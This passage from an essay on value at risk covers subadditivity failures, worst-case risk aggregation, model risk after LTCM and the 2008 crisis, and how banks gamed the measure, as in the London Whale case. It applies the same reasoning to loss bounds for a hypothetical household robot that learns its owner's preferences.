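Daníelsson and colleagues make an exception for assets whose prices barely move most of the time and occasionally jump, such as a pegged currency that the government may devalue, a high-risk bond that either pays or defaults, and certain options. They describe violations of subadditivity as a serious concern for such assets, though they consider them rare and easy to identify.

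In one example, an asset's daily return follows a standard normal distribution, except that it also suffers a shock of −10 with a probability of 0.9%. Its 99% value at risk is only 3.1, because the shock's probability is just below 1%. Two such assets, if independent, have a 1.8% chance of at least one shock, and their combined value at risk is 9.8, well above the 6.2 obtained by adding their separate values. In a similar simulation, each asset jumps with a probability of 0.5%, so the chance of at least one jump is almost exactly 1%. Subadditivity failed in 43.8% of the large samples at the 99% level and in none at the 95% level.

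Jumps of this kind may be rare among traded shares, but nearly all of a bank's loan book is exposed to them. Daníelsson and colleagues' evidence therefore supports using value at risk for the trading portfolios that the 1996 rules covered, but it does not support adding up percentiles of default risk. *In Praise of Value at Risk* recommends reporting value at risk at several confidence levels. In the two-bond example, a bank that checked the 97% level as well as the 95% level would have seen a value at risk of 100 for each bond at 97%.

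### When nobody knows how the risks are related

A bank usually has better data on each desk's losses than on how the desks' losses move together. Suppose two desks each have 100 equally likely outcomes. Each desk's six largest losses are 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and all the others are below 10, so each desk's 95% value at risk is 10. If the two desks' losses are comonotonic, meaning that they always rise and fall together, then 60 coincides with 60, 50 with 50 and so on, and the value at risk of the total is 20, the sum of the separate values.

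Another arrangement makes the value at risk even higher. Suppose that one desk's loss of 60 coincides with the other's loss of 10, 50 with 20 and 40 with 30, and the same in reverse. All six bad outcomes then produce a total of 70. Only 94 of the 100 totals are lower, so the value at risk is 70. It is this high because each large loss is paired with a small one, instead of adding to an outcome that was already beyond the percentile. In the early 1980s Makarov and Rüschendorf independently proved that, for two risks, an arrangement of this kind gives the highest possible value at risk. Expected shortfall is 40 for each desk, and the combined figure is higher when the bad days coincide (80) than in the crossed arrangement (70).

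The worst arrangement is harder to find with more than two risks. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) presents an algorithm for this, which repeatedly puts each risk's losses in the opposite order to the sum of all the others. In their later response to the Basel Committee, Embrechts and colleagues calculated the possible range at the 99.9% level for 8 and for 56 risks with the same fat-tailed distribution (κ = 2). Banks used 8 and 56 categories for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures.

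| Measure | Number of risks | Lowest possible total | Sum of the separate figures | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 8 | 31 | 245 | 465 |
| Expected shortfall | 8 | 178 | 498 | 498 |
| Value at risk | 56 | 53 | 1,715 | 3,454 |
| Expected shortfall | 56 | 472 | 3,486 | 3,486 |

Banks often treated the sum of 245 as an upper limit and deducted 10% to 30% for diversification, leaving about 170 to 220, but the true figure could have been as high as 465. The sum is an upper limit when the risk measure is expected shortfall.

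It is unclear how seriously to take the worst case. Embrechts and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which kinds of dependence produce values between 245 and 465. *In Praise of Value at Risk* calls the crossed arrangement a "circus trick" because it has to be tailored to one percentile and lowers the risk at more extreme percentiles. For the two desks above, the 98% value at risk is 70 in the crossed arrangement and 80 when the bad days coincide.

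Low correlations do not rule out a very high total, though. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers who each default with a probability of 1%, with correlations below 0.1. The worst-case 99.9% value at risk is 50 times the figure one would calculate before observing a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Suppose, for example, that all 1,000 borrowers default together with a probability of barely more than 0.1% and otherwise default independently. The correlation between any two is still just under 0.1, but the value at risk rises from about 20 defaults to all 1,000. Data from ordinary years would look almost the same whether or not such a joint default was possible.

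### Two tasks and two copies

The household robot's policy loss, 5 under 970 of the 1,000 reward functions and 100 under the other 30, resembles the loss on a bond. The worst 5% consists of 50 reward functions, of which 30 give a loss of 100 and 20 a loss of 5:

95% expected shortfall = (30 × 100 + 20 × 5) / 50 = 62

If the 30 bad losses were 10,000 each, the expected shortfall would rise to 6,002.

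Suppose the robot also does the laundry, and the loss on that task has the same distribution. It learned the owner's wishes about laundry from separate demonstrations, so the uncertainty about the two tasks is independent. Suppose also that both tasks use the same units of reward and do not interfere with each other, so their policy losses add up. The chance that at least one task has the bad loss is 1 − 0.97² = 5.91%. The total loss is 10 with a probability of 94.09%, 105 with a probability of 5.82% and 200 with a probability of 0.09%. The 95% value at risk for both tasks together is therefore 105, although the separate values at risk add up to 10. The joint expected shortfall is (0.09 × 200 + 4.91 × 105)/5, or about 107, which is below the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, 124.

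The jump from 10 to 105 exaggerates the mistake that the designers would make by adding the percentiles, because the total loss would exceed their bound of 10 with a probability of 5.91% instead of the intended 5%. But this probability rises with every added task. With ten independent tasks, the bounds sum to 50, and the total loss exceeds 50 with a probability of 26%.

Now suppose that two copies of the dish-clearing robot work in identical kitchens belonging to the same owner. The same unknown reward function determines both losses, so they are either both 5 or both 100. The total is 10 with a probability of 97% and 200 with a probability of 3%. The 95% value at risk is 10, the sum of the separate figures. It was 105 for the two independent tasks, so the copies look far safer by this measure. But a total loss of 200 is 33 times as likely with the copies, and their expected shortfall is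 higher, at 124 against about 107.

The contrast is greater still in a large deployment:

| Deployment | Sum of separate 95% values at risk | 95% value at risk of the total | Sum of separate 95% expected shortfalls | 95% expected shortfall of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent tasks | 10 | 105 | 124 | 107 |
| 2 copies | 10 | 10 | 124 | 124 |
| 1,000 independent tasks | 5,000 | 8,705 | 62,000 | about 9,000 |
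| 1,000 copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 |

With 1,000 independent tasks, about 30 go badly and the total loss is fairly predictable. But 1,000 copies have a 3% chance of all going badly at once, for a total loss of 100,000 that the value at risk does not reflect.

Many deployments fall somewhere in between. Suppose the bad cases of the two tasks overlap modestly, so that both go badly with probability 1%. The chance that at least one goes badly falls to exactly 5%, which lowers the joint value at risk from 105 to 10. But the worst cases are now worse, and the expected shortfall rises to 124.

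AI deployments resemble bonds when the system learns what people want separately in each case, for example because it performs unrelated tasks or learns from each owner's demonstrations. Each case then carries a small chance of a serious misunderstanding, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of cases. Daníelsson's defence would apply better if the policy loss varied smoothly across the posterior, as it might if the robot were unsure only how much its owner minds slowness, but it does not help when the robot is unsure whether the owner cares about the rug at all.

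Deployments resemble copies when many of them rely on the same inference, as when a company trains one policy on one set of preference data and gives it to every customer. Robots that learn from different owners can also be partly copies, because their designers make the same assumption about how reliably people demonstrate what they want.

If designers can model these links, they should draw reward functions for all the tasks jointly, add up the losses under each draw and take the percentile of the totals. Otherwise, they can add up the tasks' expected shortfalls, which gives an upper limit on the expected shortfall of the total loss if each task's posterior is right.

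## 1997 to 2020: large losses expose the models behind the number

In the late 1990s, the options trader Nassim Taleb and the finance scholar Philippe Jorion, who had written a book on value at risk, argued over whether anyone could estimate a bank's loss distribution well enough for its percentiles to be useful.

In an interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), Taleb compared value at risk to an altimeter that is sometimes defective. A pilot who trusts it will crash, but without an altimeter would look out of the window. He argued that traders who rely on value at risk hold larger positions than they otherwise would, so a misleading number is worse than none. In *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997), he added that a percentile far out in the tail is very sensitive to the choice of model, and becomes more so with each security added to the portfolio. He wanted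 risk managers to list crisis scenarios, such as the loss at a given pair of prices, without attaching probabilities to them.

Jorion (1996), in *Risk²*, had already pointed out that value at risk is an estimate with sampling error, but still considered it indispensable. Taleb set out to answer the argument that volatility can be measured much more precisely than average returns. This is true if returns are normally distributed and their volatility is constant. An estimate of the standard deviation from n days of data then has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), or 4.5% for 250 days. Taleb objected that neither condition holds. He reported that volatility varied wildly from week to week, and that portfolios of 75 securities often moved by seven or more standard deviations in quiet markets.

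They also disagreed about how people use the number. A trader with a fixed value-at-risk limit can hold twice the position if the model's risk estimate is halved, so errors in the model change the size of the bet. Defenders of value at risk replied that it would have exposed reckless bets such as those that bankrupted Orange County, California, in 1994. Taleb thought simple arithmetic could have exposed those, because a 10% fall ruins anyone who borrows enough to hold ten times their capital. He said that he and Jorion agreed on many core points, but that he wanted to suspend value at risk while Jorion wanted to supplement it. In a review of a later book by Taleb, Jorion (2001) accepted that recent data are inadequate for measuring infrequent risks, but said Taleb's scenarios were no different from the stress tests that risk managers already used.

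### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that used both value at risk and stress tests, lost 44% of its capital in August 1998. LTCM bought assets that looked cheap, sold similar ones that looked expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. The price gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. In early 1998 it held about $27 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, roughly the same ratio as the largest investment banks.

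MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a study based on interviews with LTCM's partners and other traders, describes how the fund estimated its risk. In five years of data, the correlations between its positions were 0.1 or less. To be safe, the partners assumed correlations of 0.3 and raised the volatilities as well. Their model gave an annual volatility of 14.5% of the fund's value, while the actual figure had been 11%. According to *Value at Risk* (Feridun, 2005), the fund said that it should lose 20% or more in only one year out of fifty, which is a one-year value at risk of 20% at the 98% level.

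An annual volatility of 14.5% corresponds to 4.2% a month, so the August loss was more than ten standard deviations. Feridun reports a target volatility of $45 million a day. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the month, which left it with $2.3 billion. In September, 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse and took 90% of the fund.

The crisis began on 17 August, when Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world moved into safe assets that were easy to sell, many of which LTCM had bet against. The US President's Working Group on Financial Markets found in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the losses were far larger than models estimated in more stable periods had suggested. Markets that had seemed unrelated fell together. LTCM's models had also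 assumed that it could reduce its positions quickly, but its positions were too large for that. Some of its futures positions made up more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, and a few made up well over 10%.

MacKenzie reports that the correlations rose to about 0.7. For n positions of equal size, each with standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ with every other, the standard deviation of the total is

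σ × √( n + n(n − 1)ρ )

With 20 positions, the fund's standard deviation is 7.6σ at a correlation of 0.1, 11.6σ at 0.3 and 16.9σ at 0.7. The rise from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 increases the fund's risk by 46%. A loss of ten standard deviations would then become one of about seven, which would still practically never happen under a normal distribution, so the individual positions must also have moved far more than their assumed volatilities implied.

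In MacKenzie's account, LTCM's partners knew that the inputs to their models were uncertain, adjusted them by judgement, and tested the fund against a stock market crash, a default by Italy and the failure of European monetary union. He therefore rejects the popular explanation that LTCM had blind faith in its models. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, is more critical, blaming the fund's reliance on a short history and its concentration in similar risks. Both accounts can be right, because the partners added their safety margin to correlations from five calm years. Their stress tests also show a limit of Taleb's alternative, since a list of scenarios helps only if it includes something close to what happens.

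### Calm data

A model fitted to recent data sets value at risk too low when volatility rises and too high after it falls. Suppose a bank estimates volatility from the past 250 trading days, weighted equally, and assumes a normal distribution. Daily volatility has been 1% of the portfolio for years, then jumps to 3% for 50 days and returns to 1%.

| Time | Reported 99% value at risk | True 99th percentile of losses | Chance that a day's loss exceeds the reported figure |
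|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2.33% | 2.33% | 1% |
| First turbulent day | 2.33% | 6.98% | 22% |
| After 25 turbulent days | 3.12% | 6.98% | 15% |
| After 50 turbulent days | 3.75% | 6.98% | 11% |
| The next 200 days, after calm returns | 3.75% | 2.33% | 0.01% |

The bank should expect about eight exceptions in the 50 turbulent days, whereas an accurate model would produce one every 100 days. The reported figure never rises much above half the true one, because calm days still fill most of the window. Once the market settles, the turbulent days stay in the window for another 200 days and keep the figure 61% too high.

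The clustered exceptions that O'Brien and Szerszen found in the financial crisis fit this pattern. La Caixa also had fewer exceptions on clean data in 2008 than in 2007, as expected once turbulent days had entered the data, though this is only one bank.

A shorter window, or one that gives more weight to recent days, makes the figure rise and fall faster as volatility changes. The last crisis also stops affecting the figure sooner, which leaves the bank with a lower figure when the next one begins. No weighting of past prices can reveal a jump that is absent from them. GlobalCapital's *VAR* gives the example of the Thai baht, whose fixed exchange rate kept its measured volatility low until the currency fell in July 1997.

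A fund's own past returns can be stable for the same reason. A fund that sells options as insurance against a market crash earns a steady income until a crash comes. Jorion calls a value at risk based on such a fund's past returns totally misleading, and recommends calculating it from the fund's current positions. This would show that the fund has sold the options, but someone would still have to estimate how likely a crash is.

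### When models disagree

Nobody can observe the true risk on a given day, so researchers cannot measure a model's error directly, but they can measure how much reasonable models differ. Danielsson, James and colleagues did this in *Model Risk of Risk Models* (working paper 2014, journal article 2016), using the six models they considered most common in practice. Each model estimated a one-day 99% value at risk from the previous 1,000 days of prices. They then divided the highest of the six estimates by the lowest. If all the models were equally good, this ratio would be close to 1.

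Three of the models assume normally distributed returns and differ in how they estimate volatility: one weights all days equally, one gives recent days more weight, and one is a GARCH model like the one Berkowitz and O'Brien used. The other three allow for more extreme losses. These are historical simulation, a GARCH model with fatter tails, and a method that fits a separate curve to the largest losses.

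The ratio averaged 1.76 for the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1974 to 2012. It peaked between 2.0 and 2.3 during each of the recessions that began in 1980, 1981, 1990 and 2001. It rose much higher in financial crises, to 9.52 around the crash of October 1987, 4.73 in the autumn of 1998 and 6.74 in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The ratio reached 13.89 for shares of AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008.

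Such gaps can arise after a single large loss. Suppose daily volatility has been 1% for 1,000 days, so that historical simulation and all the models that assume normally distributed returns put the 99% value at risk at about 2.3%. The market then falls 10% in a day. A model that weights all 1,000 days equally raises its figure to only 2.4%. Historical simulation hardly changes, because its figure is roughly the tenth-largest loss, which one extra large loss barely moves. A model that gives the latest day a weight of 6% raises its figure to 6.1%. The equal-weight model assumes the fall was one bad day in 1,000, while the other assumes volatility has risen. The price history gives little basis for choosing between them, because the large move has only just happened.

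The peaks exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because each is the ratio on the most extreme day of an episode, while 1.76 is an average over all days. But Danielsson and colleagues also compared average ratios, using 1,000 randomly weighted portfolios of the 100 largest US financial firms. In every crisis or recession except the 1990 recession, the average ratio was higher than in the 12 months before. The difference was statistically significant in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

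No model consistently gave the highest or the lowest figure, so a bank could not protect itself by always using the same cautious model. Similar figures are not evidence of accuracy either, because the models fit the same past prices. The researchers also suggest that models become standard because they perform well in ordinary times, when a model whose figures differed sharply from the rest might be dismissed. Before the 2008 crisis, the models gave mostly similar figures for the risk of JP Morgan's shares, but the figures then diverged sharply. In *Blame the models*, Danielsson (2008) concludes that such models are useful for frequent small losses, as in a bank's internal risk management, but unsuitable for events that threaten the whole financial system.

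### Endogenous risk

All six models treat price movements as events that traders do not influence, like an asteroid hitting the earth. Danielsson and colleagues make this comparison, drawing on work by Daníelsson and Shin (2003) on endogenous risk, which is risk that market participants create by reacting to one another. If many firms use the same measure to decide when to sell, their sales change the distribution of prices that the measure was fitted to.

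Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same asset and limit their one-day 99% value at risk to $2.33 million. With a daily volatility of 1%, each fund is at its limit. If volatility rises to 1.25%, each has to cut its holding to $80 million. One fund could probably sell $20 million without much effect. Ten funds selling $200 million at once may push the price down, which adds to their losses and raises measured volatility, so they have to sell again to stay within their limits. If they also sell other assets that they all hold, prices with no economic connection will start to fall together. Taleb had described this in his 1996 interview, giving the example of hedge funds that lost money on bonds and responded by selling their Italian, French and German bonds as well.

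MacKenzie argues that something similar happened to LTCM. Its success had led other funds and banks to copy its strategy, and by 1998 they held many of the same positions. In July the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its US arbitrage desk and quickly sold the desk's holdings, which caused losses for everyone with similar positions. After the Russian default, others began to sell too. LTCM had bet that the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, which were claims on the same group's income, would move closer in price. Instead, the premium on Royal Dutch rose from about 8% in 1997 to more than 17% at times during the crisis. On 2 September, when news of LTCM's losses spread, some bonds tied to hurricane damage fell 20% in price. Hurricanes had become no more likely, but LTCM was known or believed to own such bonds.

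These price movements are hard to explain by the Russian default alone. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews with traders, including LTCM's partners, who had a reason to emphasise other people's selling.

It is less clear that value at risk caused the selling. One trader told MacKenzie that banks closed positions when they reached their risk limits. But most of MacKenzie's examples involve managers alarmed by losses, investors who wanted their money back, or lenders who demanded more collateral. Jorion examined whether the capital rules had destabilised markets in 1998, and the trade publication Risk.net reported his conclusion under the headline *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*.

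The rules support him. The capital requirement normally followed a 60-day average, so if a bank's figure doubled overnight and stayed there, its requirement would rise by less than 2% on the first day and take 60 business days to double. The large US banks' own figures had also been slow to respond in the autumn of 1998. The slow response that led to clustered exceptions therefore also limited the pressure to sell. A more responsive measure would give each bank an earlier warning, but if all banks acted on it, they would be more likely to sell at the same time.

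### The robot beyond its demonstrations

The designers of the household robot calculated a 97% probability that its policy loss is 5 or less. That probability is conditional on their model, which includes assumptions about how people demonstrate what they want, which features of a situation matter to them, and how the kitchen responds to the robot's actions. Suppose the designers believe the whole model is right with probability q, and have no idea how large the loss is if it is wrong. They can say only that the bound holds with probability at least 0.97q. If q is 0.9, this is about 87%. They can promise 95% only if q is about 0.98 or higher.

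The designers could look for model risk by calculating the bound with several reasonable models, as Danielsson and colleagues did. If one model gives a 3% probability that the owner cares a great deal about the rug and another gives 6%, the 95% value at risk is 5 under the first and 100 under the second. But if the probabilities were 1% and 4%, the value at risk would be 5 under both. The designers should therefore compare the probabilities of a large loss as well as the percentiles.

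The demonstrations can also be calm data. Suppose the owner carried two plates at a time while demonstrating and never spilled anything. The designers conclude that spills don't happen in this kitchen. The robot learns to carry ten plates, because that is faster, and spills food on the rug one evening in 20. If a stain costs the owner 200 and the best policy would avoid spills at no extra cost, the robot's expected loss per evening rises by 200/20 = 10. Under the 970 reward functions that gave a loss of 5, the loss is actually 15. The designers expected the bound to have a 3% chance of failing, but it fails under all 1,000 reward functions.

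The error here is in the estimated chance of a spill. Bayesian inference deals better with ignorance about the owner's wishes than a bank's risk model does with price data that contain no crash. If the designers' candidate reward functions include different penalties for a stain, demonstrations without spills do not favour a low penalty over a high one, so the posterior stays as uncertain about the penalty as the prior. By contrast, price data without a crash directly lower the bank's risk estimate. Bayesian inference loses this advantage if none of the candidate reward functions has a term for stains.

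People may also change their behaviour in response to the robot. An owner who used to put papers away before dinner may leave them on the table once a robot clears it. The robot then has to deal with papers that no demonstration included, and more demonstrations from before it arrived would not help. The designers would need to collect new ones with the robot in the home, and recalculate the bound whenever the policy changes enough to create different situations.

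They could also follow Taleb and report scenarios without probabilities, for example that the policy loses 100 if the owner cares a great deal about the rug. This statement does not depend on the posterior, but it does depend on a correct model of what the robot will do in the kitchen and on someone having thought to include the rug.

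## 2001 to 2017: how banks and traders gamed the measure

A value-at-risk figure can be too low by mistake or because a bank or trader wanted it to be low. A lower figure lets a bank hold less capital and lets a trader with a value-at-risk limit hold larger positions. Both can lower the figure without lowering the risk. A trader can choose positions whose losses lie beyond the percentile used to calculate value at risk. A bank can replace its model, report less risk when it is short of capital, or pick the most lenient method the rules allow.

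### Moving losses past the percentile

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational trader would invest under a value-at-risk limit. The trader in their model is honest and knows the true probabilities. The limit requires

P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − p

where p is the permitted probability of ending below the floor, such as 1%. Subject to this, the trader maximises expected utility, which rises with wealth but by less for each extra dollar.

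The trader can buy insurance against any state of the market, but insurance that pays out in a crash is the most expensive relative to the probability of a payout. The cheapest way to meet the limit is therefore to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst outcomes, with a total probability of exactly p, uninsured. Paying for the insurance leaves the trader with less wealth in the uninsured outcomes than before.

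A small example shows the size of the effect. A trader has 100 to spend on claims that each pay 1 in only one kind of market. The claim for an ordinary market costs 0.84, the claim for a poor market 0.135 and the claim for a crash 0.025. The trader's utility is the logarithm of final wealth. Final wealth must be at or above a floor of 90 with at least 99% probability, which is a 99% value-at-risk limit of 10.

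| Market | Probability | Final wealth with no limit | With the value-at-risk limit | With a limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 107.1 | 103.4 | 103.1 |
| Poor | 9% | 66.7 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Crash | 1% | 40.0 | 38.6 | 53.6 |

The limit reduces the trader's value at risk from 33.3 to 10, but raises the loss in a crash from 60 to 61.4. The last column shows the effect of Basak and Shapiro's proposed remedy, a cap (here 1) on the cost of insuring every shortfall below the floor. Because this cost depends on the size of each shortfall, the trader buys some protection against a crash, and the crash loss falls to 46.4.

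Basak and Shapiro proved that a value-at-risk limit never reduces expected losses in the worst states, assuming a standard family of utility functions and share prices that move without jumps. In their numerical cases, these losses were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit, but in many realistic cases they were two to ten times those under a limit on expected losses.

If the market has fallen and the trader may soon end up below the floor, the limit also makes it optimal to hold more shares than a trader without a limit would, in the hope of getting back above the floor. Basak and Shapiro calculated that this makes a falling market more volatile. Their result depends partly on the assumption that prices move smoothly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden jumps and found that the trader moved towards insuring every outcome, which eased the problem.

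Before the financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS held positions of this type in the "super-senior" slices of securities backed by mortgage debt. These slices lose money only after other investors have absorbed the first losses. According to UBS's April 2008 report to its shareholders, the bank bought protection against the first few percent of losses on many of these positions, treated them as fully hedged, and recorded little or no value at risk on them. Like a bond that rarely defaults, such a position can have a value at risk of zero however large it is, so a limit on value at risk does not restrict its size. By April 2008, UBS had written down $37.4 billion in nine months on all its subprime and related holdings, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

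It is less clear that anyone at UBS exploited the measure deliberately. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, Risk.net's summary of the shareholder report, describes a bank that relied too heavily on value at risk and was overconfident about subprime assets. UBS's mortgage desks asked for higher risk limits in 2007, while the bank's analysts were warning about the subprime market, but people who believed the near-zero readings would also have asked for higher limits.

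### Changing the model: the London Whale

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies defaulting. The trades, made in London, were so large that they became known as the "London Whale" trades. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded telephone calls.

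The unit, called the Chief Investment Office, had two reasons to want a lower value at risk. The figure counted against its trading limit, and a related figure helped determine the bank's capital requirement, which management had told the unit to reduce. On 22 December 2011 the unit's head of credit trading proposed cutting its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base the capital requirement, by $13 billion. Model changes would supply $7 billion of this, including $0.5 billion from the value-at-risk model, and reducing positions would supply $2 billion.

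The unit was already preparing a new value-at-risk model. An analyst who worked with the traders wrote it in two months, under pressure from the head of credit trading, and had never designed one before. On 16 January 2012 the unit exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank past its limit of $125 million. The breach lasted four days. The unit's chief risk officer told his superior that the new model would cut the unit's value at risk by 44%, to $57 million. On 23 January JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when they expected the new model to be in use. The subcommittee found no other significant step to reduce the value at risk.

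The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, described what followed in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The new model cut the portfolio's value at risk by 50% on its first day. The portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value over the first three months of 2012. It would have broken both limits under the old model, but it broke neither again under the new one.

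The new model also contained mistakes. Staff typed trading data into its spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's investigation found a formula error that lowered the result, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. In May the bank went back to the old model, and the unit's figure nearly doubled. Some of the fall in January was therefore accidental, but reviewers had less chance of catching the mistakes because the unit was hurrying them.

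JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it had planned the new model for more than a year, to comply with new Basel rules, and that the old one was too conservative. The analyst pointed out that the bank had had no exceptions in the previous year, whereas a 95% model should produce 12 or 13. This was good evidence that the figure had been too high, because if exceptions are independent, an accurate 95% model has about a three in a million chance of going a year without one. But the evidence covered only the whole bank in the previous year's markets, and the unit was about to triple one risky portfolio.

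The Senate report accepts that the unit's staff thought the old model overstated their risk. It bases its charge of manipulation on emails and calls in which the staff discussed lowering the figures as a goal. In March 2012, for example, the head of credit trading wrote that the unit had challenged the value-at-risk method to "have the model changed". JPMorgan's investigators conceded that the pressure may have made the bank's model reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's judgment and execution in early 2012 "poor".

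According to the bank's lead federal examiner, JPMorgan calculated the old figure by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, rather than taking a strict percentile. Under a normal distribution, the average of the worst eighth of outcomes is 1.65 standard deviations from the mean, the same as the 95th percentile, so the bank could present it as a 95% figure. Averaging the tail made it harder to hide large losses beyond the percentile, but it could not stop the bank from replacing the whole model.

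Another of JPMorgan's models did indicate the risk. It estimated, with 99% confidence, the most that the unit could lose in a year of stressed markets. At the end of February 2012 the estimate reached $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the unit dismissed it as "garbage". The final loss was close to the estimate, though partly by coincidence, since the model estimated a loss that should be exceeded only 1% of the time, rather than the most likely loss.

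The analyst looked for a way to lower this figure too. The capital rules applied one model to some credit derivatives and another to others. He suggested dividing the positions between the two models in whatever way gave the lowest total, and called the rules an "immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Colleagues told him not to put such ideas in emails. The bank still let him design the initial split, provided that positions could not move afterwards.

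### Reporting less risk when capital is scarce

The London Whale is one unusually well-documented case. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for underreporting in public data from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter between 2002 and 2013.

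They counted exceptions instead of comparing levels of value at risk. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, but an accurate 99% figure should still produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. If exceptions become more frequent when a bank is short of capital, greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the increase. The incentive to underreport is strongest then, because a lower figure saves capital immediately and any penalty comes later.

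Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the benchmark, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. To separate the effect of capital from that of the crisis, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%.

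A crisis could produce the same pattern without any gaming. Banks that were badly prepared for 2008 would have lost capital and also had models that kept failing. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues used the three-zone backtest, in which a bank's multiplier starts to rise at the fifth exception in a year. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, while a bank with four can expect to enter the yellow zone. Their models should be similar in quality, but the second bank has less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks with up to three exceptions averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, and those with four to eight averaged 2.38. In a narrower comparison, banks with two or three averaged 0.50, and those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

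This test is suggestive but weak, partly because only 24 observations lie in the yellow group. Exceptions also cluster when a model adapts slowly, so a bank with more exceptions in one quarter would tend to have more in the next even if it reported honestly. The more informative result is that low equity increased exceptions by more in the yellow group than in the green group (p = 0.06), and that the estimated difference grew when the researchers compared banks closer to the threshold. They also found that reported value at risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity, as it would if the bank chose its volatility assumptions to its own advantage.

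The penalties did little to discourage underreporting on this scale. If returns are normally distributed, a bank that reports 20% less than its true 99% value at risk will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier from 3 to 3.75. Its capital requirement is then 3.75 × 0.8 = 3.0 times its true value at risk, the same as for a bank that reports accurately. Before the exceptions accumulate, it must hold only 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times, and even the maximum multiplier of 4 raises this to only 3.2 times. The Basel Committee had designed the increases to restore the intended coverage, so they largely cancelled the benefit of underreporting but added little punishment. The remaining deterrents were the supervisor's attention and the risk of losing permission to use the model.

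### Identical portfolios, different figures

Two banks can report different figures because they hold different positions or because they measure the same positions differently. To isolate the second cause, supervisors gave 15 international banks the same hypothetical portfolios and asked each to measure them with its own models. The Basel Committee published the results in *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), and that December it published a second exercise that used more complex positions. It reported significant variation in both exercises, and the variation typically increased with the complexity of the positions.

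Since the portfolios were identical, the differences had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' rules, but that does not make them evidence of gaming. Danielsson and colleagues' six standard models disagreed even about a simple index of US shares, and no bank had a stake in their results. Banks must choose how many years of data to use, how to weight recent days and how to value positions that rarely trade. Complex positions require more of these choices, so honest disagreement would also grow with complexity.

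The exercise could also miss gaming. The Senate report cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who argued that each bank designs its model to require as little capital as possible for its own portfolio. Such a bank might still give an average or even a high figure for a hypothetical portfolio it would never hold. The Basel Committee itself noted that test portfolios show how far banks' figures could differ, not how far they actually do.

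Better evidence of gaming comes from which banks choose lenient methods. If the choices reflected honest disagreement, they should have little to do with how badly a bank needs capital. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' simulation methods, the length of their price histories and the holding periods they assumed. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. This correlation doesn't establish what the banks intended, since a weak bank might use a simpler method because it cannot afford a better one. But it is consistent with Begley and colleagues' finding, from different data, that risk figures were least reliable at the banks with the most to gain from reporting low ones.

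### The defences

JPMorgan's independent model review group failed to stop the unit. It approved the new model despite unanswered questions about how the model worked and how the unit would run it. JPMorgan's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later found that the bank was using 40 value-at-risk models that the group had disapproved, and concluded that the group lacked standing within the bank. Some of the unit's own risk staff did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, according to CFO's account of the bank's internal investigation.

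The approval rules also had a gap, because banks needed the regulator's permission for models that set capital but not for those they used only to manage risk internally, such as the one behind the unit's trading limit. After its examination, the regulator made JPMorgan recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets.

An easier check is to run a new model alongside the old one. The subcommittee heard that JPMorgan normally did this for several months and studied any differences. In its report, the subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. Levin went further in his letter and asked regulators to promote standard models and limit banks' discretion. Standard models would remove many opportunities for gaming, but they would lose the main advantage of internal models, which is that they can fit a bank's actual positions.

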